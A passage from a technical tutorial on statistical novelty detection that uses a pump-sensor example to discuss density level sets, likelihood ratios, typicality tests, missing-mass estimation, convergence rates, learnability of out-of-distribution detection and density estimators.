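and $R$ catches at least as many states from $q$ as $S$ does.

If $q$ is uniform over the range of the sensors, its density is a constant $c$ and the ratio is $c/p(x)$. The best test then flags the states with the lowest density, which is the same rule as in the definition of ε-novelty. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) extends this to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Ranking by likelihood ratio catches the largest share of novel states at every false alarm rate, so no other ranking can have a larger AUROC. When $q$ is uniform, ranking by low density gives the same order and therefore the same AUROC.

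Their derivation also shows that $q$ need not be uniform. Low density is the best score whenever the likelihood ratio depends on $x$ only through $p(x)$ and rises as $p(x)$ falls. For example, if a fault raises the standard deviation of the temperature from 1 degree to 2, the ratio grows with distance from the usual temperature, so low density is still the best score. But if a failing sensor sticks near the usual value, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the ratio is highest where $p$ is highest, and low density has an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

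Whether novel states are uniform depends on the scale, as in the earlier problem with coordinates. Novel vibrations spread evenly in millimetres per second are not spread evenly in decibels. Choosing μ therefore amounts to guessing where novel states will fall. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation can always make the novel states uniform. The percentile method that flattens $p$ would also flatten a well-behaved $q$, but applying it requires knowing $q$.

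### What low density is worth when the alternative is unknown

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that $p(x)$ alone says nothing about the likelihood ratio. If a share λ of incoming states comes from $q$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular state does:

$$P(\text{novel}\mid x)=\frac{\lambda q(x)}{\lambda q(x)+(1-\lambda)p(x)}.$$

This probability rises with $q(x)/p(x)$, and two states with equal density under $p$ can have very different values of $q$.

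In the paper's example, normal states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and novel states follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. For the pump, this could be a fault that heats the motor by 2 degrees. The likelihood ratio of novel to normal is $e^{2x-2}$, so a reading 2 degrees above the usual value is about 7 times as probable under the fault as under normal running, while a reading 2 degrees below is about 1/400 as probable. A density threshold treats the two readings alike because they have the same density under normal running. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detects 52% of the novel readings, while a threshold on high temperatures alone detects 64%. The AUROC is 0.855 for the density threshold and 0.921 for the temperature threshold.

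The paper then compares how well different normal distributions, all with standard deviation 1, work as models for the detector. The model centred on 0 describes the normal readings perfectly, but detection keeps improving as the centre moves towards minus infinity. A model centred on −3 already has an AUROC of about 0.921, although it describes the pump very poorly. A more accurate density can therefore make a worse detector, and the paper reports the same effect in experiments with image models.

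However, the improvement depends on knowing that the fault produces heat. If the fault cools the motor by 2 degrees, the AUROC of the model centred on −3 drops to 0.08, while that of the true density stays at 0.855. If heating and cooling are equally likely, the likelihood ratio grows with distance from the usual temperature in either direction, and the true density gives the best test. The example proves that knowing $p$ is not enough to determine the best test, but it doesn't show that low density is a poor choice for someone who has no idea what the fault will do.

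No test works against every alternative distribution. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% leaves a region with 95% of the normal probability unflagged, and it misses every novel state from a distribution confined to that region. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) examined how often real novelties fall in such regions, using 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. For each dataset, they fitted a neural density model to half of the normal rows, then tested it on the other half and all the anomalies.

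Flagging low density gave an average AUROC of 0.858, the best of 14 methods, followed by 0.836 for the runner-up. On the *yeast* dataset it scored below 0.5, but so did most of the other methods, which suggests that the anomalies were hard to separate from the normal rows. Kim and colleagues contrast these results with those of image models, which often assign higher densities to novel images than to normal ones. They attribute the difference to the larger number of dimensions in images and the strong correlations between pixels. They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, an advantage the technician lacks because it requires known anomalies.

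### Learning about the alternative from unlabelled states

The technician may have no confirmed faults but plenty of recent readings that nobody has checked. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, show that such readings can reveal the right ratio. Let a share λ of them come from $q$ and the rest from $p$, so that their density is $m(x)=(1-\lambda)p(x)+\lambda q(x)$. Dividing by $p(x)$ gives

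$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x)}=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

For any positive λ, this ratio ranks states in the same order as $q(x)/p(x)$. The technician can therefore train a classifier to separate the clean file from the unchecked readings and use it to detect novelties, without knowing λ or labelling any readings.

The method can find novelties where normal states are common. A single reading from the stuck temperature sensor looks ordinary, but a thousand of them cluster near the usual value more densely than $p$ predicts, and the classifier can learn to recognise the excess.

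Scott and Blanchard tested the idea on standard classification datasets, treating one class as normal and the other as novel. On *splice*, where the classes overlap considerably, flagging low density had an AUROC of 0.42, and the method with unlabelled data had 0.95. On *banana*, where the classes are well separated, the scores were 0.92 and 0.93. Half of the unlabelled states were novel in both datasets. On a third dataset, where only 10% were novel, the unlabelled data still raised the score from 0.82 to 0.89.

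The smaller λ is, the more an error in the classifier matters. When λ is zero, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions, so its outputs may be arbitrary. As a safeguard, the paper proposes adding a small share of artificial, uniformly distributed states to the unchecked readings. If these readings contain no real novelties, the artificial states dominate the comparison and the method goes back to flagging low density. If there are real novelties, they outnumber the artificial states.

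The same reasoning provides a minimum for λ. If a test has false alarm rate α and flags a share $s$ of the unchecked readings, then

$$\lambda\ge\frac{s-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, if a test with α = 5% flags 14.5% of last week's readings, at least 10% of those readings were novel, apart from sampling error. All of this assumes that normal readings still follow $p$. If the clean file dates from January and the unchecked readings from July, the classifier will learn to separate winter readings from summer ones, even if both are normal.

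### Typical sets

When a state consists of many readings, it can have high density and still be unusual. For example, a plant might have 1,000 independent sensors whose readings, measured in standard deviations from their usual values, follow a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. A state's squared distance $r^2$ from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so it is close to 1,000. The distance is therefore close to $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$, and for about 95% of states it is between 30.2 and 33.0.

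The density is nevertheless highest at the origin. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{1000}{2}\log 2\pi-\frac{r^2}{2},$$

so the log density at the origin is about 500 higher than at a usual state, and the density itself is about $10^{217}$ times higher. States almost never occur near the origin because there is so little room there. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{999}$, and the product of this volume and the density peaks at about 31.6.

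For α = 5%, the level set is a ball with radius 32.8, which includes the origin. If all 1,000 sensors report exactly their usual values, the plant is in its least novel state by the density definition, but a technician would suspect that software had replaced the readings with averages.

This is compatible with the level set being the smallest set with 95% of the probability. The part of the ball within 28 of the origin contains about one normal state in ten million, but it takes up less than one part in $10^{68}$ of the volume, so leaving it out would hardly make the set smaller. Uniformly distributed novel states would almost never land there, so excluding it would not improve a test designed to detect them. If a fault replaces readings with averages, $q$ is concentrated at the origin, and low density is the wrong score for detecting it.

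Information theory offers another idea of what is ordinary. The entropy $H$ of a distribution is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own states, and the typical set contains the states whose value is close to that average:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\delta.$$

For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $H=\tfrac d2(\log 2\pi+1)$, and the condition simplifies to $\tfrac12|r^2-d|\le\delta$, which describes a shell. For the plant, a δ of 44 includes about 95% of normal states but excludes the origin, where the negative log density is 500 below its average. For a single temperature, the condition with 95% coverage accepts everything within 1.96 degrees of the usual value, just as a density threshold does.

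The textbook definition uses the average of $-\log p$ over a long sequence of independent draws. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches $H$, so nearly all long sequences are typical. *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs with diffusion models, applies the definition to single high-dimensional states. This works for the plant because the log density is a sum over 1,000 independent sensors, so the law of large numbers applies across the sensors in a single state.

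### Typicality tests

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the typical set into a practical test. The test averages $-\log p$ over a batch of new states and compares the result with the average over the training data, which is an estimate of $H$. It flags the batch if the difference in either direction exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out normal data and measuring how much their averages varied.

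In one experiment, a neural model trained on photographs of objects and animals gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. With a false alarm rate of about 1%, the typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It did much worse on a more varied collection of photographs that resembled the training images, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 images. For a model trained on faces, the log densities of unrelated photographs matched those of the faces almost exactly, so no threshold could separate them reliably.

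These failures follow from the test's design. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains that the test monitors only the average log density of the batch and is expected to detect only shifts that change that average.

In a gambling den where everybody cheats, the dice land on six 58% of the time and on each other face 8.4% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 rolls is 100 sixes, which is about $10^{35}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 58 sixes and 42 other results. Yet a player who rolled 100 sixes would arouse suspicion even there, because sequences with about 58 sixes are so numerous that they have nearly all the probability. A typicality test flags the run of sixes, but a test that flags only low-probability sequences accepts it.

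Neither method works for fair dice. Every sequence of 100 rolls, including 100 sixes, has probability $6^{-100}$, so its $-\log p$ equals the entropy exactly and it counts as perfectly typical. Le Lan and Dinh use percentile coordinates to give all continuous states the same density, and they point out that a typicality test then accepts everything.

The likelihood ratio explains why people are suspicious anyway. A die that always lands on six gives the run of sixes a probability of 1, compared with about $10^{-78}$ for a fair die. Even if only one die in a million is loaded this way, cheating is by far the better explanation. Any particular irregular sequence of the same length is just as improbable with a fair die, but no likely method of cheating would have produced it. This explanation again requires some idea of the alternative to a fair die.

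### What should be typical?

One could instead count the sixes, but any such summary detects only some irregularities. A fair die gives about 17 sixes in 100 rolls, so 100 sixes would be an extreme result. But the repeated sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is just as suspicious, and it also contains about 17 sixes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises this objection against typicality in general. In the plant with 1,000 sensors, the distance from the origin is nearly always close to 31.6, and the average of the 1,000 readings is nearly always close to 0. A state in which every sensor reports exactly 0 has a typical average but a far from typical distance. If every sensor reports exactly 1, the distance is 31.6 and the state passes a typicality test, even though the average is 1, about 32 standard deviations from its expected value. The log density happens to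 depend on the distance and not on the average, but according to the paper there is no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

*StressDream* (2026), a paper on testing robot control with generated video, therefore describes a typical sample by a set of statistics that should all be close to their expected values. Checking them would catch both of these states. Someone still has to choose the statistics, and adding more makes normal states more likely to fail at least one check unless each check becomes more lenient.

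The decision also concerns how finely to distinguish states. In another example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model of breeds then gives every dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat, which is useless for detecting other animals. A model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" gives both a probability of 50% and can detect a horse as novel, but it can't detect an unfamiliar breed of dog.

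## What a finite sample can and cannot establish

The technician doesn't know the training distribution $p$ and has only the 43,200 recorded states. The results below treat the $n$ normal states as independent draws from $p$. Readings taken a minute apart are not independent, because a motor's temperature changes slowly, so the file holds less information than these results assume.

### Many densities fit the same sample

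In the earlier example, motor temperature followed a standard normal distribution and the threshold was 0.05 per degree. At 3 degrees above the usual value the density is about 0.0044, so that temperature is ε-novel. A second pump could have almost the same distribution, plus a spike at 3 degrees that is a millionth of a degree wide and has a probability of one in ten million. Inside the spike the density is over 0.1 per degree, so for this pump 3 degrees is not novel. Only about one month in 230 would include a reading from the spike, and in all other months the file could not be used to tell the two pumps apart.

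No method of analysis can avoid this, because both pumps produce the same kind of file except in those rare months. The probability that a method gives a particular verdict can therefore differ between the pumps by at most 0.43 percentage points. If a method correctly calls 3 degrees novel for the first pump 95% of the time, it wrongly calls it novel for the second pump more than 94.5% of the time.

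A hole works the same way. Removing all the probability from a gap a millionth of a degree wide at the usual temperature lowers the density there from 0.40 to zero, so the most ordinary reading becomes novel. About 98% of monthly files would have no reading in the gap even without the hole. Spikes and holes can have any position, height and width, so infinitely many densities fit any given file. A longer recording rules out some of them, but narrower spikes and holes always remain possible.

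Knowing the probability of every event would still not determine the density at a single point, because changing $p$ at one temperature changes no integral and therefore no probability. Statisticians avoid this ambiguity by choosing the continuous version of the density where there is one, which is already a mild smoothness assumption.

A sensible technician will dismiss a spike a millionth of a degree wide because they know from working knowledge of motors, not from the file, that nothing in a motor could produce it.

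### What holds without smoothness

A sample does limit the probability of a whole region. Let $A$ be a region that the technician chose before looking at the data. If its probability is $3/n$ or more, the chance that all $n$ states miss it is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^n\le e^{-3}\approx 0.05.$$

If no sampled state fell in $A$, the probability of $A$ is therefore below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, if none of the 43,200 temperatures lies between 5 and 6 degrees above the usual value, the bound is one reading in 14,400, so such temperatures occur less than once every ten days on average.

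Dividing this by the region's volume $V$ gives a limit on its average density, $3/(nV)$. Between 5 and 6 degrees, the average density is below 0.00007 per degree, far under the threshold $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An empty range must be at least $3/(n\varepsilon)$ wide, here 0.0014 degrees, for the limit to put its average density below $\varepsilon$. Because the limit applies only to the average, the density could still exceed $\varepsilon$ in a narrow part of the range.

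The bound holds only for a region chosen independently of the data. For example, the gaps between the recorded temperatures contain no readings, but together they hold practically all the probability. To check many regions, one can name them all beforehand and use a larger bound. With $k$ regions, the bound $\ln(20k)/n$ holds for all the empty ones at once with 95% confidence. For 1,000 regions it is $9.9/n$, only about three times the bound for one.

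### The total probability of unseen states

When states are discrete, the sample also gives a rough estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all states absent from the sample. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), its study goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence in search of new variants.

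The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that a new draw gives an unseen state is the number of states seen exactly once, divided by $n$. The reasoning is to leave out each draw in turn and check whether its state appears among the other $n-1$ draws. Each check is a trial of whether a new draw gives a state absent from the existing sample. The left-out state is absent from the other draws exactly when it occurs once in the full sample, so the fraction of the $n$ trials that give an unseen state is the Good–Turing estimate.

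The algebra confirms this. Let state $j$ have probability $p_j$, and let $K_1$ be the number of states seen exactly once. Any of the $n$ draws could be the one that produces state $j$, and the other $n-1$ must miss it, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{K_1}{n}\right]=\frac1n\sum_j n\,p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

The last sum is the average missing mass of a sample of $n-1$ draws, since such a sample misses state $j$ with probability $(1-p_j)^{n-1}$, and a missed state adds $p_j$ to the missing mass. Increasing the sample to $n$ draws changes this average by at most $1/n$.

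If 50 states occur exactly once in 1,000 draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 50/1,000 = 0.05, so about one new draw in 20 from the same distribution will be a state missing from the sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$. For 1,000 draws, that is a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points. No estimator can guarantee a mean squared error much below $0.25/n$, which for 1,000 draws is a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. The missing mass itself varies little between samples. For any distribution, the probability that it exceeds its average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2n}$, a bound that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes from earlier work. With 1,000 draws, an excess of 5.5 percentage points or more has a probability of less than 5%.

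These guarantees limit only the absolute error, which can still be large relative to the probability of an unseen state when that probability is small. If no state occurs exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimate is zero, but the true probability could be one in 10,000 or one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator makes the ratio of the estimate to the true probability approach one for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

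The estimate also doesn't identify the unseen states that hold the missing probability. Suppose the pump has 165 unusual readings, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. A sample of 1,000 draws will miss about 100 of them and catch about 50 exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.05. If there are a billion conceivable readings, those 100 are scattered among nearly a billion others that the sample also missed. Swapping the probabilities of one of the 100 and an impossible reading would leave the sample just as likely, so we can't tell the two apart from the sample. Yet with ε at 1 in 10,000, only the impossible reading is ε-novel.

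*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the idea to continuous states by drawing a ball of a chosen radius around each recorded state. The missing mass is then the probability that a new state falls outside all the balls, and the estimate is the share of recorded states with no other recorded state within that radius. If 216 of the 43,200 pump states have no such neighbour, about 0.5% of new normal states will have none either. A technician who flags every state outside the balls can therefore estimate the number of false alarms without assuming anything about smoothness. The estimate does not show whether a particular flagged state has density below ε.

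### What smoothness adds

Assume now that the density of the motor temperature never changes by more than 0.25 per degree for each degree of temperature. The standard normal density satisfies this, since its steepest slope is 0.24. If the density at 3 degrees were 0.05 or more, it could fall to zero no sooner than 0.2 degrees away on either side. The triangle under those two slopes has an area of

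$$\tfrac12\times 0.4\times 0.05=0.01,$$

so at least 1% of all readings, about 432 in the file, would have to lie between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees. A standard normal distribution produces about 81. The technician can conclude with great confidence that 3 degrees is ε-novel. Even 300 independent readings would be enough if none fell in that range, because the $3/n$ bound then puts its probability below 1%.

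Statisticians describe a density's smoothness with a number β. With β = 1, the density near a point differs from its value at that point by at most a constant times the distance between them. With β = 2, it differs from a straight line by at most a constant times the squared distance. With larger β, curves can approximate it more closely still.

The simplest estimate of a density is the earlier one, which counts the states in a small box, or window, around $x$. It has two sources of error. A window of width $h$ blurs the density, which causes an error of order $h^\beta$ (for β above 2, the estimator needs special weights to achieve this). It also contains only about $nh^d$ states in $d$ dimensions, and chance variation in their number causes an error of order $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. Widening the window increases the first error and reduces the second. They balance when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$,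 and the total error is then of order

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Halving the estimation error takes $2^{2+d/\beta}$ times as much data. For β = 2, the factor is about 6 with one sensor and 128 with ten. With ten sensors, halving the blur requires a window narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which has 1/32 of the original volume. Halving the chance variation requires four times as many states in the window. The total is 32 × 4 = 128 times the data, so a technician with one month of readings from ten sensors would have to record for more than ten years.

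This effect is called the curse of dimensionality. It is weaker when the density is smoother. With ten sensors and β = 10, halving the error takes only 8 times the data. But β is an assumption that the technician can't check from the file, because adding a tiny spike to a smooth density destroys its smoothness without making it fit the data any worse.

### Why the level set can be easier to find

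A novelty detector needs an accurate density estimate only near its threshold, which here is 0.05. At the usual motor temperature the density is 0.40. An estimate of 0.30 would be poor, but it is still far above the threshold, so the classification doesn't change. At 2.1 degrees the density is 0.044, and an error of 0.01 can change the classification.

*Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (Rigollet and Vert, 2009) analyses the direct approach of estimating the density and keeping the states where the estimate exceeds ε. It shows that the density has to be smooth, and the estimate accurate, only where the density is close to ε. Elsewhere the density can be much rougher, and the estimate can improve much more slowly as the sample grows, as long as the estimate ends up on the correct side of ε.

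Their result also depends on the volume of states whose density is close to ε. Like Steinwart and colleagues, they assume that for small $t$, the states whose density is within $t$ of ε have a volume of at most $Ct^r$, though they leave out states with density exactly ε. This is often called the margin condition. In the usual case, $r=1$, the density crosses ε with a nonzero slope.

The rates follow from a short argument. If the estimated density is off by about $e$ near the threshold, it can misclassify only states whose true density is within $e$ of ε. Their volume is at most about $Ce^r$. Rigollet and Vert also measure the error in a second way, by weighting each misclassified state by $|p(x)-\varepsilon|$, which makes borderline mistakes count for little. Every weight is at most about $e$, so this weighted error is of order $e^{1+r}$. Inserting the rate for the density gives

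$$n^{-(1+r)\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

for the weighted error and, apart from a logarithmic factor, $n^{-r\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for the volume. The table gives the increase in data needed to halve each error when β = 2 and $r=1$.

| Number of sensors | To halve the density error | To halve the weighted error of the level set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 11 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 11 times |
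| 50 | 134 million times | 12,000 times |

The comparison somewhat overstates the level set's advantage. With $r=1$, the weighted error is the square of the density error, so halving the weighted error requires only a 30% reduction in the density error. The misclassified volume shrinks no faster than the density error. The more solid advantage is that the density estimate can be poor wherever the density is far from the threshold.

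Rigollet and Vert proved that no method can improve on these rates when $r\beta\le1$. Their proof uses a smooth version of the spikes and holes. They start with a flat density equal to the threshold, divide the space into small cells, and add a low bump to some cells and a matching dent to others. Each bump or dent moves its cell to one side of the threshold but is too slight to detect reliably from $n$ states. The cells have a width of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. Ignoring constants, bumps that go undetected can therefore span 0.12 of the range for 43,200 readings from one sensor with β = 2, and 0.47 of the range for ten sensors.

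Suppose states with density exactly ε count as ordinary. If the density equals ε across a whole region, as with the evenly spread temperatures earlier, an estimate that is too low by one part in a billion flags the entire region as novel. To prevent this, Rigollet and Vert flag a state only if its estimated density is below ε by more than a small margin. The margin is larger than the likely error of the estimate and shrinks as data accumulate.

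Level sets can also be estimated by assuming that their boundary is smooth, rather than the density, as Tsybakov (1997) showed in *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*. In two dimensions, he considered level sets whose boundary is a curve around the origin, and estimated the curve piece by piece by maximising the excess mass (the probability inside minus ε times the area). When the boundary has smoothness 2 and the density crosses the threshold with nonzero slope, the misclassified area shrinks as $n^{-2/7}$. When the density jumps at the boundary, it shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. Halving the area takes about 11 times the data in the first case and fewer than 3 times in the second, because a jump leaves no states with density close to the threshold. Tsybakov proved that no method has a better rate under these assumptions.

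### Errors of coverage and errors of shape

A detector can flag the wrong number of normal states, or it can flag the right number in the wrong places. Ohn, whose formula for excess volume separates these two errors, also worked out how fast each can shrink. The setting is the density of an outcome given known conditions, such as the pump's three readings given the outdoor temperature. Let $d_X$ be the number of conditions and $d_Y$ the number of readings. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable rates are

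$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d_X)}\ \text{for coverage},\qquad n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d_X+d_Y)}\ \text{for excess mass}.$$

Excess mass is the penalty for misplaced states, given by the integral in the earlier formula. The number of readings affects only the rate for excess mass. With one condition, the coverage error shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$ for β = 2, whether the pump has three sensors or 1,000. This is because the coverage of a fixed region is a proportion, which can be estimated by counting, whereas the best shape depends on the density at every point of the boundary. Ohn shows that a suitable calibration attains the coverage rate even if the density estimate never approaches the true density.

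Correct coverage is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. Ohn demonstrates this with a rule that uses no data. The rule divides the space into tiny boxes, accepts 95% of the volume of each and flags the rest. For any smooth density, it accepts almost exactly 95% of normal states, but whether it flags a state is unrelated to how novel the state is.

The region's shape depends on how the estimate ranks states near the threshold. Ohn finds that the bound on the extra volume caused by a bad shape depends on how the estimate's error is measured. If the largest error anywhere is $e$, the extra volume is at most of order $e^2$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If only the root-mean-square error near the boundary is $e$, the bound weakens to order $e^{4/3}$, because an estimate that is accurate on average can still have a few large errors near the threshold. For an error of 0.01,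 the bound is about 0.002 instead of 0.0001, ignoring constants.

### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned at all

The rates so far are for estimating the level set. Separating normal states from those of an alternative distribution $q$ is harder, because the technician's file contains no states from $q$. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a method trained only on normal states can succeed. They call detection learnable for a class of pairs $(p,q)$ if some method's expected error approaches the best possible as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the class. The error counts false alarms and missed novelties, weighted by the share λ of novel states.

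Detection is not learnable if every pair is allowed, because the two distributions can overlap. In the earlier example of a fault that heats the motor by 2 degrees, flagging temperatures above 1 degree gives the fewest errors if half of all readings come from the fault. If one in 100 does, the best cut-off is 3.3 degrees. Normal readings contain no information about λ, so no number of them can determine the best cut-off.

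*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the work by Fang and colleagues, proves a similar impossibility for the AUROC, even though the AUROC doesn't depend on λ. Different novel distributions can require different rankings, as faults that heat the motor and faults that cool it do, and normal states alone don't determine which ranking a method should learn.

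Fang and colleagues showed that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable when the method chooses from a set of detectors that has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, and whose detectors can accept infinitely many states. In ordinary classification, by contrast, finite VC dimension makes learning possible. For detectors built from neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible states is finite and the network is large enough.

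The pump's rounded sensors meet this condition, with a billion possible readings. One method that works here is flagging every reading that is not on file. It never misses a novel reading, because without overlap none can be on file, and its false alarm rate is the missing mass. The problem is therefore learnable, but the method is impractical in the worst case. The worst distribution over a billion states requires about 7 billion readings to bring the false alarm rate down to 5%, and collecting them at one a minute would take 14,000 years.

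Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable whenever a set of detectors is simple enough for ordinary classification and contains a perfect detector for every pair. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this with a set in which each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The normal states can't be used to work out which number is the exception. A method that accepts all unseen numbers misses the novel states, and one that flags them all also flags nearly every normal state. They also proved that, over all pairs without overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error below λ(1 − λ). When half the states are novel, this bound is 25%, compared with an error of 50% for guessing.

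Positive results need assumptions that prevent novel states from lying between normal ones, such as a minimum distance τ separating normal from novel states. Fang and colleagues associate this separation with tests in which the normal and novel images differ in both content and style, such as handwritten digits and photographs of textures. Under this assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts every state within τ of a recorded one. It misses no novelties, and its false alarms gradually disappear as the accepted states cover more of the normal region. If that region has a known maximum size, the technician can calculate in advance how many readings will be enough. Otherwise the method still succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of readings is enough for every distribution.

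Fang and colleagues left open what happens when novel states can lie arbitrarily close to normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri found that assuming $p$ is smooth can replace assuming a minimum distance, provided normal and novel states still don't overlap. A smooth $p$ must fall gradually to zero before the novel region begins, so little normal probability can lie near the border. Their method for this case estimates $p$ and accepts the states where the estimate is high enough, which is the same rule as flagging ε-novel states. The guarantee doesn't extend to the overheating motor, because its readings overlap with normal ones.

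## Estimating the density: Gaussians, kernels and neighbours

Flagging every state whose estimated density is below ε requires an estimator, a procedure that computes a density from the normal states. Estimators mostly agree where normal states are plentiful. In the gaps between normal states, where a novelty detector has to decide what to flag, their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

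Ten readings are enough to show this. A technician measures a motor's temperature in degrees above that of the room, five times while the motor is idle and five times while it runs:

$$0,\;0.1,\;0.2,\;0.3,\;0.4\quad\text{and}\quad 10,\;12,\;14,\;16,\;18.$$

The running readings are the idle ones stretched by a factor of 20 and shifted. We then have to decide whether each of three new readings is novel: 7, in the wide gap between the groups; 1, just above the tight idle group; and 13, halfway between two of the running readings.

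### A single Gaussian

The simplest estimator assumes that the training distribution is a bell curve, so it has to find only a mean and a variance. The ten readings have a mean of 7.1. Their squared deviations from it add up to 516.2, and dividing by $n-1=9$ gives a variance of 57.4 and a standard deviation of 7.57. The estimated density is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{7.57\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-(x-7.1)^2/(2\times 57.4)}.$$

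At 7 degrees this comes to 0.053, close to the peak. At 0.2 degrees, in the middle of the idle group, it is 0.035. A temperature that never appears in the readings therefore has a higher density than one in the middle of a group that makes up half of them. The densities at 1 and 13 degrees are 0.038 and 0.039, so 7 degrees counts as less novel than either.

With several sensors, the variance becomes a covariance matrix $S$, which holds the variance of each sensor and the extent to which each pair of sensors rises and falls together. The usual novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean $m$,

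$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-m)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(x-m)}.$$

For one sensor, this distance is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the mean, which is 0.01 for $x=7$, 0.78 for $x=13$ and 0.81 for $x=1$. As Ruff and colleagues note, scoring by this distance is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian and evaluating the log density, because $-\log\hat p(x)$ equals $\tfrac12D(x)^2$ plus a constant.

Unlike checking each sensor separately, using $S$ accounts for linear relationships between sensors. Suppose temperature and vibration have a correlation of 0.9. A state with both readings 2 standard deviations above their means has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If the vibration is instead 2 standard deviations below its mean, the distance is 8.9, although each reading is just as far from its mean as before.

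A Gaussian for three sensors has only 9 numbers to estimate, so a month of readings determines them well. But more data can't correct the assumption that the readings have a single centre. If the motor spends half its time idle and half running, a Gaussian fitted to a million readings will still peak in the gap between the idle and running readings.

### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture allows several centres. Its density is the weighted sum of bell curves that Roberts and Tarassenko used, and its novelty score is minus the logarithm of that sum. Fitting it is circular because the technician could easily estimate the curves after assigning the states to them, or assign the states after estimating the curves, but starts with neither.

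The standard solution, expectation–maximisation, alternates between the two. It starts from a guess and computes what share of each state $x_i$ to credit to each bell $k$:

$$r_{ik}=\frac{w_k\,N(x_i;m_k,S_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,N(x_i;m_j,S_j)}.$$

It then resets the weight $w_k$ to the average of these shares, and sets $m_k$ and $S_k$ to the mean and covariance of the states, counting each state in proportion to its share. No round lowers the likelihood, which is the density that the model gives to the whole sample. The process can stop at a result that is not the best, so software usually tries several starting points.

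The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no maximum unless the Gaussians have a minimum width, because a Gaussian centred on a single data point can shrink without limit, which makes the density at that point grow to infinity. Mixtures also require choosing the number of Gaussians. With too few, the mixture has the same fault as a single Gaussian, and with too many it fits noise in the sample. Ruff and colleagues give such difficulties as one reason kernel estimates are more common, but note that mixtures have been useful in predictive maintenance, where each Gaussian can represent a typical state of a machine.

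### Histograms

A histogram divides the space into cells and assumes that the density is constant within each. If $k_j$ of the $n$ normal states fall in cell $j$, which has volume $V_j$, the estimate anywhere in that cell is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k_j/n}{V_j}.$$

Cell width and edge position both affect the result. Two nearly identical states on opposite sides of an edge can get very different scores, and moving the grid by half a cell can swap the scores. An empty cell has an estimated density of zero, so every state in it is infinitely novel, whether the cell is next to a crowded one or far from all the data.

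Three sensors with 20 intervals each give 8,000 cells, so 43,200 readings average about five per cell. Ten sensors give about ten trillion cells, nearly all of which must be empty.

### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate does without cells. It centres a small bump on every normal state and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{K(u_1)+K(u_2)+\dots+K(u_n)}{nh},\qquad u_i=\frac{x-x_i}{h}.$$

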